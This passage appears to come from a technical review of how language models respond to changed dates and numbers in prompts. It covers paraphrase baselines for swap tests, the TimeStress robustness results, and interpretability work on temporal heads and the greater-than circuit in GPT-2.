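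The paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the edit. On a question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 write paraphrases that changed the same share of tokens as the edit, to within half a percentage point where possible. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase replaced only "somewhat" with "fairly".

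They then compare the two effects item by item:

Δᵢ = D(original, edited) − D(original, paraphrased)

Here D measures how far apart the model's answer probabilities are for two versions of item i. A paired t-test checks whether the average Δᵢ is above zero. Pairing helps because some prompts are sensitive to any edit, and the subtraction removes much of that sensitivity.

One choice for D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of answer probabilities and M is their average,

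JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The divergence runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for completely different ones. It detects more than the flip rate because it uses the size of every shift. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same and the flip rate misses the change, but the divergence is about 0.02. A fall from 51% to 49% counts as a flip, although the divergence is only about 0.0003. In simulations with effects of known size, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects that the flip rate almost always missed.

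Yang and colleagues applied this to MedPerturb, a dataset used in earlier work that found gender and writing style influence models more than they influence medical experts. Using 100 patient descriptions, they ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three yes-or-no questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama 3.1 models and five measures. After correction for multiple testing, only 5 were significant, all for adding colourful language with the smaller model. None of the gender edits had a detectable effect.

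Repeating the original prompt is not a sufficient baseline, because paraphrasing a sentence can change a model's output as much as editing a fact in it. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated sampling did, but in 12 of those 14 the change was no larger than the change from paraphrasing.

With only 100 descriptions, the tests could have missed modest effects, and a paraphrase that slightly alters the meaning makes the baseline too high. Still, the method can detect effects. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender flipped 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. With 4,472 biographies, the method also found a gender bias in Qwen3-32B's guesses about whether someone was a professor or a nurse, although the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the baseline.

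### Applying the baseline to numbers

The method applies directly to label-preserving changes. Writing "twelve" for "12" should not affect the answer more than any other small rewording. Yang and colleagues ran a check of this kind by raising the patient's age by one year and asking about gender. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect beyond the paraphrase baseline, and the fifth was borderline.

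Label-flipping changes are different because the answer should change. In the medical tests, an effect beyond the baseline is a fault, whereas in the Obama test it is the least we would expect. The direction matters too. A model that became more confident in Obama after the change to 1998 would have a large divergence and be badly wrong. We can instead compare signed changes in ℓ, the log probability of "Barack Obama":

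[ℓ(2011) − ℓ(1998)] − [ℓ(2011) − ℓ(2011 reworded)] = ℓ(2011 reworded) − ℓ(1998)

The original question cancels out of the comparison, so the test is whether a reworded 2011 question still scores higher than the 1998 one. A researcher should check this across many facts and wordings.

Matching the length of the edit is awkward in a question this short, where the year may be up to four of about a dozen tokens. Swapping one correct year for another, such as 2011 for 2014, is often a better baseline because it is the same kind of edit but the answer should stay the same. If the probability of "Barack Obama" changes as much between 2011 and 2014 as between 2011 and 1998, the model is probably not using his term of office. *NumPert* (2025) includes a similar control for false claims, replacing one wrong number with another.

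The divergence also requires the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and it doesn't suit long free-form answers. In those cases researchers have to use flip rates and test more items.

### Are the two values otherwise comparable?

A new value can differ from the old one in frequency, length, tokenization or plausibility, and any of these could affect the result.

Small digits are more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, a number starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar skew in the training text of OLMo 2. They then gave six open models problems whose answers contained every digit equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. The skew was even stronger in the first wrong digit of incorrect answers. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B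 had to double the last number of a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, but it picked 1.81. It did not make this mistake with a list ending in 8.51 and 1.05. Changing 8.26 to 1.05 could therefore make a problem easier for reasons unrelated to the task. Larger numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, as critics have complained about GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with changed numbers.

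The length of a changed value matters most when the value is part of the text being scored. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one, so a longer value tends to score lower whether or not it is true.

Tokenizers split the same date in very different ways. For 10271606, which stands for 27 October 1606, Bhatia and colleagues report these splits:

| Model | Tokens |
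|---|---|
| OLMo | 10, 27, 16, 06 |
| GPT-3 | 1027, 16, 06 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 | 102, 716, 06 |
| Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek | single digits |

One study scores how far a date's split into tokens departs from a clean division into year, month and day. Across six models, worse splits went with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.61 over four periods and −0.42 over six formats. These figures mix models of different sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of splitting. The period also matters. GPT-4o-mini got 70.5% right for dates from 2010 to 2025 but 61.7% for dates before 2000, so changing 2011 to 1998 in a sentence moves the date into a period where the model was less accurate.

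Their follow-up, *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compares how well accuracy is predicted by splitting and by how neatly a model's internal representations order years along a line. This ordering predicted accuracy much better than splitting did in English, German and Chinese, but splitting was the stronger predictor in Arabic and Hausa. These are correlations too, and the models were mostly small.

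How a tokenizer splits numbers still seems to affect stronger models when they calculate. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) finds that GPT-5 misaligns digits less often when a number's length is divisible by three, which fits a tokenizer that groups digits in threes. Replacing a six-digit number with a seven-digit one could add errors unrelated to the changed fact.

A model can reject an implausible value, such as the 20,713 ft hill, using general knowledge instead of the source. Running the same claims without the source would test for this. If the model rejects the altered claims just as often, the source is making no difference.

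For facts about the world, a crossed design removes many of these problems at once. We use two years and two names, so that each year is right for one name and wrong for the other:

[ℓ(Obama | 2011) − ℓ(Obama | 1998)] − [ℓ(Clinton | 2011) − ℓ(Clinton | 1998)]

If 1998 lowers the log probability of both names equally because it is rare, badly split into tokens or odd, the effect appears in both brackets and cancels. Any difference in how common the two names are also cancels. The association between a particular name and a particular year does not, so a model that relies only on such associations can still pass.

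### When the right answer is unclear

Some changes have no clear label. Both Bush and Obama were president in 2009, so either name is a defensible answer for that year. Niwa and colleagues leave such years out, as does TimeStress. This makes the labels clearer, but it removes the dates on which a model that uses the term of office would differ most from one that uses how often a name and a year appear together. Asking about exact days allows these dates to be included with clear labels.

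Scoring can also allow a margin of error. *MMhops-R1* (2025), a study of multi-step questions about images and text, accepts answers that are off by one year. This is reasonable when sources disagree about a date, but in a swap test it would hide the errors that matter near the date when a fact starts or stops being true.

Rounding complicates tests that change quantities. As *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains, people usually accept 50 as an approximation of 52, but saying 52 when the true value is 50 can mislead because it implies precision. Changing 52 to 50 may therefore preserve the label, while changing 50 to 52 flips it. The word "about" widens the range of acceptable values by an unspecified amount.

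Models don't always read numbers as people do. Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, found that people slightly preferred exact readings for sharp numbers such as $51, whereas models strongly preferred them for round numbers such as $50. *CogGym* (2026) reports that newer models also differ from people. In one example, someone says that a new laptop cost $51. People put the probability that it cost exactly $51 at 19%, while GPT-5.2 put it at about 80% and a Gemini model at 100%. Such a low price for a laptop invites a non-literal reading, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary figures. But if a test's labels depend on how people understand a number, a model can be marked wrong for taking it literally.

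### Controls for a sound swap test

- Check the correct answer after every change, and leave out values that rounding or "about" could excuse.
- Include dates close to the start and end of a fact, using exact days where the year is ambiguous.
- Keep the format, unit, roundness and number of digits the same, and check how the model's tokenizer splits both values.
- Use each value where it is right and where it is wrong.
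- Add label-preserving edits of the same size, such as another correct year or a short rewording.
- Compare the effects item by item, check their direction, and correct for the number of tests.
- Include one edit that must change the answer and one that must not.
- If the task is to check a claim against a source, run it without the source as well.

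## Do models know in which years a fact was true?

Open models from 2024 usually place a well-known fact in roughly the right period, but they rarely separate all the right dates from all the wrong ones. The most detailed evidence comes from TimeStress, a dataset of dated questions by Ammar Khodja and colleagues.

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues had already put a year in front of questions in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2022), which introduced TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank statements about facts that change. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) describes TempLAMA as 50,000 relations from Wikidata, each tied to a time. It also lists the problems that Dhingra and colleagues discuss: a model may average over conflicting facts from different years, forget some of them, or be poorly calibrated about time.

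These tests usually report the share of questions a model answers correctly. A model that scores 80% might date four facts in five perfectly or make a few mistakes on every fact. TimeStress distinguishes these cases by reporting both the win rate and robustness, which credits a fact only if the model wins every comparison.

### The versions of TimeStress

TimeStress has 2,003 popular facts of 86 kinds, including marriages, offices held, band memberships and the countries that cities belonged to. The study has several versions, and their numbers differ. The first, *On the Robustness of Temporal Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2025), used only 600 facts of six kinds, such as heads of state and members of sports teams. It tested nine open models from the OpenELM, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 450 million to 70 billion parameters. It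 used each in a basic form and an instruction-tuned form (trained further to follow requests). Of these 18 models, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 27B did best, with a robustness of about 27% over all three levels.

An April 2025 version of the paper introduced TimeStress and reported a robustness of only 6% for the best model. A June revision reported 11%, as did the abstract published in August.

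| | April 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the five best models | 72–83% | 78–87% |
| Robustness for years | about 10% | 17% |
| Robustness over all three levels | 6% | 11% |
| Failed transfer between levels | 38% | 28% |

The revised text gives no reason for the change. The dataset is the same size in both versions, so new facts are an unlikely cause. The June figures are better to use because they match the published abstract, and they do not change the main conclusion.

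Gemma 2 27B was also the most robust model on TimeStress, and its score fell from 27% to 11% when the researchers changed the facts and dates. Robustness therefore doesn't measure what share of all facts a model "knows".

### What a win rate leaves out

A model can have a win rate above 87% with a rather poor idea of the dates. Suppose someone held a post from mid-1960 to mid-1968. A model's probability for the name peaks in 1968 and falls off evenly on both sides, so it places the term about four years too late. TimeStress would draw years from 1924 to 2004, of which seven are correct (1961 to 1967) and 72 are incorrect. The model fails to win only 28 of the 504 comparisons, because most of the wrong years are decades away and easy to beat. Its win rate is therefore 94%, but its robustness is 0.

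Real models show a broadly similar pattern. Averaged over all facts and models, the log probability of the answer rises as the year approaches the period when the fact was true and falls as it moves away. In the first version of the study, the average was highest in the years when a fact began or ended, not in the middle of that period.

Some errors are much stranger than misplacing the start or end of a fact's validity period. Ammar Khodja and colleagues selected the facts on which a model got at least 95% of comparisons right, which suggests that it has learned them fairly well. They then looked at which wrong years the model still ranked above a correct one. The distances below are absolute values of α, so the validity period ends at 0.5. The second column converts them into years outside Obama's presidency.

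| Distance of the wrong year | For Obama, years outside his term | Share of errors, plain text | Share of errors, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4 or more | 19% | 25% |
| 2 or more | 12 or more | 9% | 13% |
| 3 or more | 20 or more | 6% | 8% |
| 4 or more | 28 or more | 4% | 5% |

The April version put the first of these figures at 28% instead of 19%.

The last row is the most worrying. A person who knew that Obama left office in 2017 would not find 1980 a better fit than 2014. But the first row is less surprising than it looks, because TimeStress draws wrong years from up to five durations away. At least 80% of these years are one or more durations away, even after years later than 2020 are removed. If the errors were spread randomly over the wrong years, at least 80% of them would be that far away, but only 19% are. The models were more than ten times as likely to prefer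 a nearby wrong year as a distant one, so their preferences do track when these facts held, with occasional lapses.

Distant errors remain even on facts with a win rate of 99%. Ammar Khodja and colleagues conclude that this weakness is inherent in current models and suggest that language models may never be fully robust. Results from 18 models of about the same age are limited evidence for such broad claims.

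### From years to months and days

Even in the revised figures, the five most robust models often had a perfect score on a fact at one level of date precision but not at another. Gemma 2 27B kept its perfect score from years to months on 74% of facts, and its rates for the other changes in precision were between 68% and 88%. The models generally did worse when going from a coarser date to a finer one.

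One explanation is that the models may not apply the rule that a month belongs to its year. Another is that they may not have learned exactly when the fact began and ended, in which case a perfect score for years was partly luck. To tell these apart, the researchers took each wrong year, a month in that year and a day in that month, and checked at each level whether every correct date scored higher than the wrong one. The results for years, months and days differed mostly for dates close to the start or end of the fact. Far from the period when the fact was true, they matched almost perfectly, though never completely.

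This favors the second explanation, which would also explain why a reminder of how years, months and days relate helped so little (from 73% to 76% in the revised figures), since the reminder doesn't include whether a term ended in 2016 or 2017.

### Which facts do models date best?

Models did better on more recent facts and on more popular ones, though the correlation between popularity and robustness was only 0.065. Because TimeStress contains only popular facts, this correlation probably understates how much popularity matters in general, and the researchers regard the models' scores as an upper bound for facts overall.

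Facts that lasted longer had higher win rates, which Ammar Khodja and colleagues find puzzling. They reject the explanation that long-lasting facts have fewer competing answers, because facts with more competing answers had higher win rates. A simpler explanation may be that the test scales the range of years with the fact's duration. Misplacing a four-year term by two years therefore lowers a model's score about as much as misplacing a thirty-year term by fifteen, so a model whose error is always around two years will score better on long facts.

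Different models were also robust on different facts. Between them, the five best models were robust on 384 facts, but all five were robust on only 34 of these (9%). Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so we would expect more overlap if a perfect score depended only on how well the training text covers a fact. Small chance differences in training or wording probably determine many of the borderline cases.

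### Is one loss enough to fail a fact?

Ammar Khodja and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that language models are limited as stores of facts tied to dates. They describe the errors as "certainly rare, but critical", and say humans would not make them.

Strict scoring alone can't explain why robustness is so low. A single loss among hundreds of comparisons sets a fact's score to zero, and some facts did fail by a single comparison, but most failures weren't that close. The highest average win rate among the five best models was 87%, and this average includes the facts with perfect scores. Excluding those can only lower it, so the facts that a model failed lost at least 13% of their comparisons on average, or about 100 out of 814.

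A better objection is that the test scores the probability of one exact name instead of asking the model for an answer. If a model gave "Obama" a higher probability than "Barack Obama" when the sentence contained certain years, it could fail comparisons without being wrong about who was president. The model also can't reason in writing first, which would give it a chance to recall when a term started and ended.

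The researchers give practical reasons for comparing probabilities. Some questions, such as which countries border France, have several right answers, so a model can give a different one without lacking the fact being tested. Comparing probabilities avoids this problem and the need to judge free-form answers. The researchers also cite earlier work in which probability-based scores correlated reasonably well with models' written answers. To check that the results weren't just due to the format, they repeated the test with the question as a user's message and the name as the reply. Robustness fell slightly on average, but the effect varied by model.

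TimeStress gives good evidence that these models' probabilities only loosely follow the periods in which facts were true, but weaker evidence about how often such a model would give a user the wrong name.

### Questions with a wrong year

Wallat and colleagues scored models' written answers. In one example, Mistral 7B correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but it gave the same answer for 1970, 1995 and 2010, when he was not in office.

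For a larger test they took 3,000 questions from ArchivalQA, a dataset based on the *New York Times* archive from 1987 to 2007. They randomly moved the year in each question forwards or backwards by 1, 5 or 10 years and scored the new answer against the original one. In a separate test they removed the year. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the original one. The last column counts only questions that the model answered correctly both with and without the year.

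| Model | Right year | 1 year off | 5 years off | 10 years off | No year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.3 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.2 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 29.8 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 15.2 |
| Jamba 1.5 | 38.5 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Command R+ | 40.4 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| GPT-4 | 43.1 | 13.3 | 17.0 | 13.3 | 23.0 |

It isn't clear whether a fall in this score is bad. Wallat and colleagues treat it as a loss of robustness, since people misremember dates and a useful system might still give the answer they wanted. But if the correct answer is different in the new year, a model that tracks the fact should change its answer. Wallat and colleagues didn't work out the correct answer for each new year, so the score doesn't distinguish models that were confused by a harmless mistake from models that correctly followed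 the change.

The last column is more informative. Models kept between 51% and 60% of their correct answers when the question had no year, so a correct answer to a dated question is often no evidence that the model used the date. But the models clearly weren't ignoring the year, because a year that was wrong by one moved every model further from the original answer than having no year did. A year that was wrong by five did the same for four of the six models.

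All six models lost less with a five-year shift than with a shift of one or ten years. Wallat and colleagues suggest this is because the questions include recurring events, such as elections every four years, but a five-year shift doesn't match a four-year cycle. The scores at one and ten years are also suspiciously similar. They are identical to a tenth of a point for five of the models and differ by 0.1 for the sixth, although ten years should usually be a much bigger change than one. The results for putting events in order contain similar repeats, such as Qwen scoring 81.1% for events that are 1, 10 and 100 years apart. A fault in the data or the processing seems more likely than a real effect, so the smaller loss at five years shouldn't carry much weight.

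### Asking for the year instead of the person

A model that knows when Bush was president should be able to answer both "Who was the American president in 2005?" and "When was Bush the American president?". Wallat and colleagues tested this with 10,000 facts from Wikidata. GPT-4 answered the first kind of question correctly for 31.4% of the facts, but answered both kinds correctly for only 16.5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 7.3% and 3.0%. When the six models answered the first question correctly, they got the second wrong roughly half to two thirds of the time.

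A model's answers to two questions about the same fact sometimes directly contradict each other. In one example, a model answered that the footballer Bernardo Corradi played for Fiorentina in 2006, but when asked which years he had played there, it answered that he never had.

The true loss is probably smaller than the measured loss. The reversed question is harder because it asks for a whole period, such as 2001 to 2009, while the original requires only that one year fall inside it. Wallat and colleagues also graded the answers with a program that, as they found in another test, handled different date formats poorly.

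In the other test, models had to date events from Wikipedia's pages for individual years. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0% of events and the exact day for 56.3%. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right year for 52.8% and the exact day for 13.0%. Most of Llama's wrong years were fairly close, but one was off by more than 300 years, and its dates tended to be too recent.

Models that could date events could not always order them. With two events from the same year, GPT-4 picked the earlier one 53.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. This rose to 70.1% for events ten years apart and 86.6% for events a century apart. Llama stayed near 50% even for events a century apart, although it had given the exact year for more than half of the events in the dating test. The models apparently didn't retrieve and compare the two dates before answering, though they might well do so if they reasoned in writing.

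### Old office-holders and new ones

A model can also name the wrong person because it favors an earlier office-holder over a later one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 handovers from 2010 to 2024 among heads of state and government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They compared the probabilities that four small open models gave the old and new holders, first with a question in the present tense and then with one that began "As of" and a date in the new holder's term.

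Without a date, each model preferred the old holder in 53% to 54% of cases. Some of this may be close to guessing, because many of the chairpersons and coaches are obscure. To exclude people the models had never learned about, Hossain and colleagues kept only records in which the new holder's name got a probability of at least about 5% per token on average in the dated question. Among these records, adding the date switched the model's preference from the old holder to the new one in between 4.1% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) and 10.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of cases.

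They also emphasize that in such cases, a date at the start of the prompt brought back the newer name 61% to 81% of the time. This shows that a model can have the newer fact and still prefer the older one. But they chose these cases because a date had already helped, so the figure doesn't measure how often a date helps in general. Llama had about 600 such cases, compared with roughly 4,700 in which it preferred the old holder. Adding a date to the question is worth doing, but it won't fix most outdated answers from models this small.

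Whether a wrong name is an error about dates depends on when the model's training data ended. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Llama 2, using a cutoff of September 2022. Asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, the model answered Toshiba. Sharp owned it by then, and the model could have learned this because the change came before the cutoff. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Tom Wolf instead of Josh Shapiro, who took office after the cutoff, so better handling of dates would not have corrected the answer. A swap test that includes years after a model's cutoff will count both answers as the same failure unless the researcher separates them.

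Late years can also make a test too easy. Elbadry and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal values whether a fact had changed since the cutoff. When they used only questions about years after the cutoff, the classifier's score fell by 0.09 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With all years included, a late year in the question was a strong hint that the fact had changed.

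### Stronger models and reasoning

These studies mostly used models that are now two or more years old, and let them answer without a reasoning trace. There are fewer recent results on dated facts. *MINED* (2025) tested models that take both images and text by asking for the same knowledge with no date, with a period and with a specific time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of these models, failed to recall about 15% of the facts.

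Smaller models do much worse on obscure facts, even if they can reason, because reasoning can't recover a date that the model never stored. For *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles* (2026), researchers sampled 400 dated questions, such as which position the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held in September 1999 (he was minister of finance). OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from 2025, could answer hardly any of them.

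Reasoning can help a lot when the model has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with and without reasoning. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. It counted as known if the model could answer four questions about it correctly, two phrased in the original direction and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33%. Across models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but didn't know without it, and it helped most with rare facts and reversed questions.

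The models had much less trouble with reversed questions when they only had to choose the right answer from four options. This suggests that some failures in the reversal test by Wallat and colleagues were also failures of recall, and that the models may have stored the dates.

Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that change over time, so their percentages don't apply to terms of office or marriages. A dated question also requires the model to check whether the year falls inside the period it recalls, which is easy once the start and end dates are written down. For a strong reasoning model, most of the remaining errors on popular facts should therefore come from dates it has stored wrongly or can't retrieve. Running TimeStress with written answers, with and without reasoning, would test this.

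## What happens inside a model when the year in the prompt changes?

In the models researchers have traced, the year in a prompt affects the answer in two ways. It changes how the model represents the subject of the sentence, and it acts directly on the position where the model produces its answer. Tracing these effects requires reading and changing a model's internal values, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models, mostly with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

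### Layers, heads and patching

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head can bring information about "2010" to the word "for" in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". A feed-forward network then processes the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute the probability of each possible next token.

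Activation patching takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the 2010 prompt and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the same prompt with 2020, but replace the values at one position in one layer with the saved ones.
3. Compare the output with that of an ordinary 2020 run.

Ronaldo played for Real Madrid in 2010 and Juventus in 2020. If the patch shifts the model's prediction from Juventus towards Real Madrid, the replaced values carried at least part of the year's effect.

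Minimal pairs suit this method because the two prompts line up token by token, so every value in one run has a counterpart in the other, and only the year can make them differ. If the second prompt also named a different player, a patch would mix the effect of the year with the effect of the name. If the new year had more tokens than the old one, the positions after it would no longer match.

In four open models, Niwa and colleagues replaced the internal values at the last token of the subject's name with values from a prompt containing a different year. This raised the score of the answer for the year the values came from, lowered the score of the answer for the year in the patched prompt, and hardly affected the subject's answers for other years. The effect was largest in the middle layers. By those layers, the models apparently represented "Ronaldo" as something closer to "Ronaldo in 2010".

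They also blocked particular positions from receiving information from the year. Blocking the subject in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer, as did blocking the final position from the middle layers onwards. Blocking the words in between, such as "played", had much less effect. For most questions, information from the year reached the final position both through the subject and directly. The balance between the two routes varied by question but was similar across the models. On the direct route, late feed-forward layers turned the year into a preference for one answer.

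When Niwa and colleagues replaced "played for" with another relation, a different mix of attention heads carried information from the subject to the final position. Changing the year altered this mix far less. So the year mainly changes what the subject's representation contains, while the relation affects which heads take information from it.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

In an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced a simpler task that requires no stored facts. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32, whichever war it is. The model has only 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so they could test every part.

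They generated 10,000 sentences from 120 nouns, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". They left out years that GPT-2 treats as a single token, because the model would never normally complete such a year from its first two digits. Their main measure was

probability difference = P(end year later than start year) − P(end year not later)

GPT-2 scored 81.7% on average. A model that always predicted 99 would score 100%, so a second measure checked for a sharp cutoff at the start year. On average, GPT-2 gave the year just after the start year a probability 6 percentage points higher than the year just before it.

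The contrasting prompt replaced the start year's last two digits with 01. Almost any end year is possible for a war that began in 1701, so a part given this prompt no longer provides information about a cutoff at 32. Ordinary patching changes a part's output everywhere it is used, including in all later parts. Hanna and colleagues used path patching, which changes the output along only one chosen path. For example, they could change what feed-forward layer 10 adds directly to the final output without changing what it passes to layer 11.

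The identified circuit consists of seven attention heads and the last four feed-forward layers, numbered 8 to 11. The heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence and directly make "32" more likely. Layers 9 and 10 then raise the probabilities of the years after 32. Layer 11 mainly raises the first 50 or so, which limits how long the predicted war can last. Layer 8 affects the output mostly through the other three layers. The ten most important neurons in layer 10 together produce a rough version of the comparison, though no single neuron in that layer makes it alone.

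Running the model with the 1732 sentence inside the circuit and the 1701 sentence everywhere else gave a probability difference of 72.7%, about 89% of the original. Swapping the two sentences lowered the difference to −36.6%, which means the model gave impossible end years more probability than possible ones. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task and nearly sufficient.

They then tried other prompts:

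| Prompt | GPT-2's prediction | Role of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A war started in 1732 and ended in 17… | Later years (correct) | Recovers 98.8% of performance |
| A price ranges from $1732 to $17… | Higher prices (correct) | Recovers 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17… | Higher numbers (correct) | Recovers 67.8% |
| 1732 is smaller than 17… | Always 32 (wrong) | GPT-2 uses other parts |
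| A war ended in 1732 and started in 17… | Later years (wrong) | GPT-2 uses the same circuit |

Adding another feed-forward layer and two heads raised the recovery for the number sequence to 90.3%. GPT-2 also used the circuit for years BC, and again predicted higher numbers even though the end year should be lower. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general arithmetic, because it works in several contexts but GPT-2 does not always use it in the right ones.

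### Temporal heads

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for the parts of a language model that handle facts that change over time. For each fact, such as the president of South Korea, they built separate circuits for 1999, 2004 and 2009. They estimated how much removing each connection would lower the log probability of the right answer for that year, and kept only the connections that mattered most. They also built circuits for facts that don't change, such as the colour of a fruit's inside, and compared the two groups.

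Most feed-forward layers appeared in circuits for both changing and unchanging facts. In Llama 2 7B, however, two attention heads, a15.h0 (head 0 in layer 15) and a18.h3, appeared in almost every circuit for changing facts and in none for unchanging ones. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads, and they also found one in Qwen 1.5 7B and one in Phi-3 mini. The heads also contributed, though less, when a phrase like "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" replaced the year in the prompt.

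To test the heads, the researchers set the heads' output to zero, a form of ablation. The first two columns of results show the average probability, in per cent, that the model gave the right answer among a set of candidates. The last column shows the model's score out of 100 on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test.

| Model | Changing facts | Unchanging facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
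| Qwen 1.5 7B | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3 mini | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The losses occur on facts that change over time, as we would expect from temporal heads, but they vary a lot between categories. Phi-3 has the biggest average drop, and almost all of it comes from questions about defence budgets, where the probability fell from 73.7% to 11.5%. The average drop over the other six categories was 0.7 percentage points. Nearly half of Llama's drop comes from questions about each year's most popular film.

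The models were less sure of the changing facts than of the unchanging ones, which could explain why ablation affected the changing facts more. The questions about presidents are a fairer comparison, because the models were about as sure of these answers as of the unchanging facts. Ablation lowered the probability of the right president by 5.1 points in Llama and 7.8 in Qwen, while no category of unchanging facts fell by more than 0.5 points in either model. This supports the claim that the heads carry information about time. But Llama still gave the right president a probability of 75.6% without them, so most of the year's effect must reach the answer some other way.

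Park and colleagues also used the heads to edit answers. They took a head's output from prompts where the model was confident about a year, multiplied it by up to six, and added it at the year in a prompt that the model had answered incorrectly. In one example, this changed Llama's answer for the president of Russia in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, which is correct. Head a18.h3 produced the most successful edits in Llama. Park and colleagues don't give an overall success rate, and the method had little effect on Phi-3.

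Feed-forward layers carry information about time too. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) split the activity of these layers in three small models into many narrow features. In Gemma 2 2B, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 were active for every year they tried. Others were active only for particular years, including one for the coronavirus pandemic. Qwen3 4B also had features for particular periods, but Llama 3.2 1B showed this pattern only to a limited extent.

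Inverting the 31 shared features weakened the year's influence on the answer. For prompts about 2020, Govindan and colleagues took the probability of the answer to a question about the most recent case and subtracted the probability of the answer for the stated year. This difference rose from −0.052 to +0.036, so the more recent answer became slightly more probable than the one for 2020. Inverting 31 random features instead left the difference at −0.050.

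*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) also points to the feed-forward layers. It compares the circuits models use when a prompt states a time and when it only implies one. In six of seven models, the two circuits overlapped heavily, with nearly the same feed-forward layers but different attention heads. It therefore seems that models don't keep track of time in a single place, and that temporal heads are only one of the ways the year reaches the answer.

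### Do models represent years in order?

If a model places years along a line, it should confuse 2011 with 2012 more often than with 1998. Researchers can look for such a line by training a probe, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's internal values. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama 2 models the names of historical figures, the titles of songs, films and books, and news headlines. They trained linear probes to predict the year of death, the release date or the publication date. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes' R², the share of the variation in dates that they explain, was 0.84 for historical figures, 0.89 for songs, films and books, and 0.75 for headlines.

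When Gurnee and Tegmark left a century of historical figures out of the probe's training data, the probe placed those people in time almost as well as before, so it wasn't just memorising which names belonged to which century.

But some names reveal their period through their spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same dates from short runs of letters, without a language model. By Garg's figures, spelling alone explains about 60% of the variation in years of death, 45% in the dates of headlines and 16% in the dates of songs, films and books. The probes on the largest model explained more than half of the remaining variation in each case. So the internal values contain information about dates beyond the spelling, but less than the original scores suggest.

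A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. For more direct evidence, they had Llama 2 7B complete phrases saying that a famous work "was written in 19" and found that changing the value of a single neuron was enough to change the decade it predicted.

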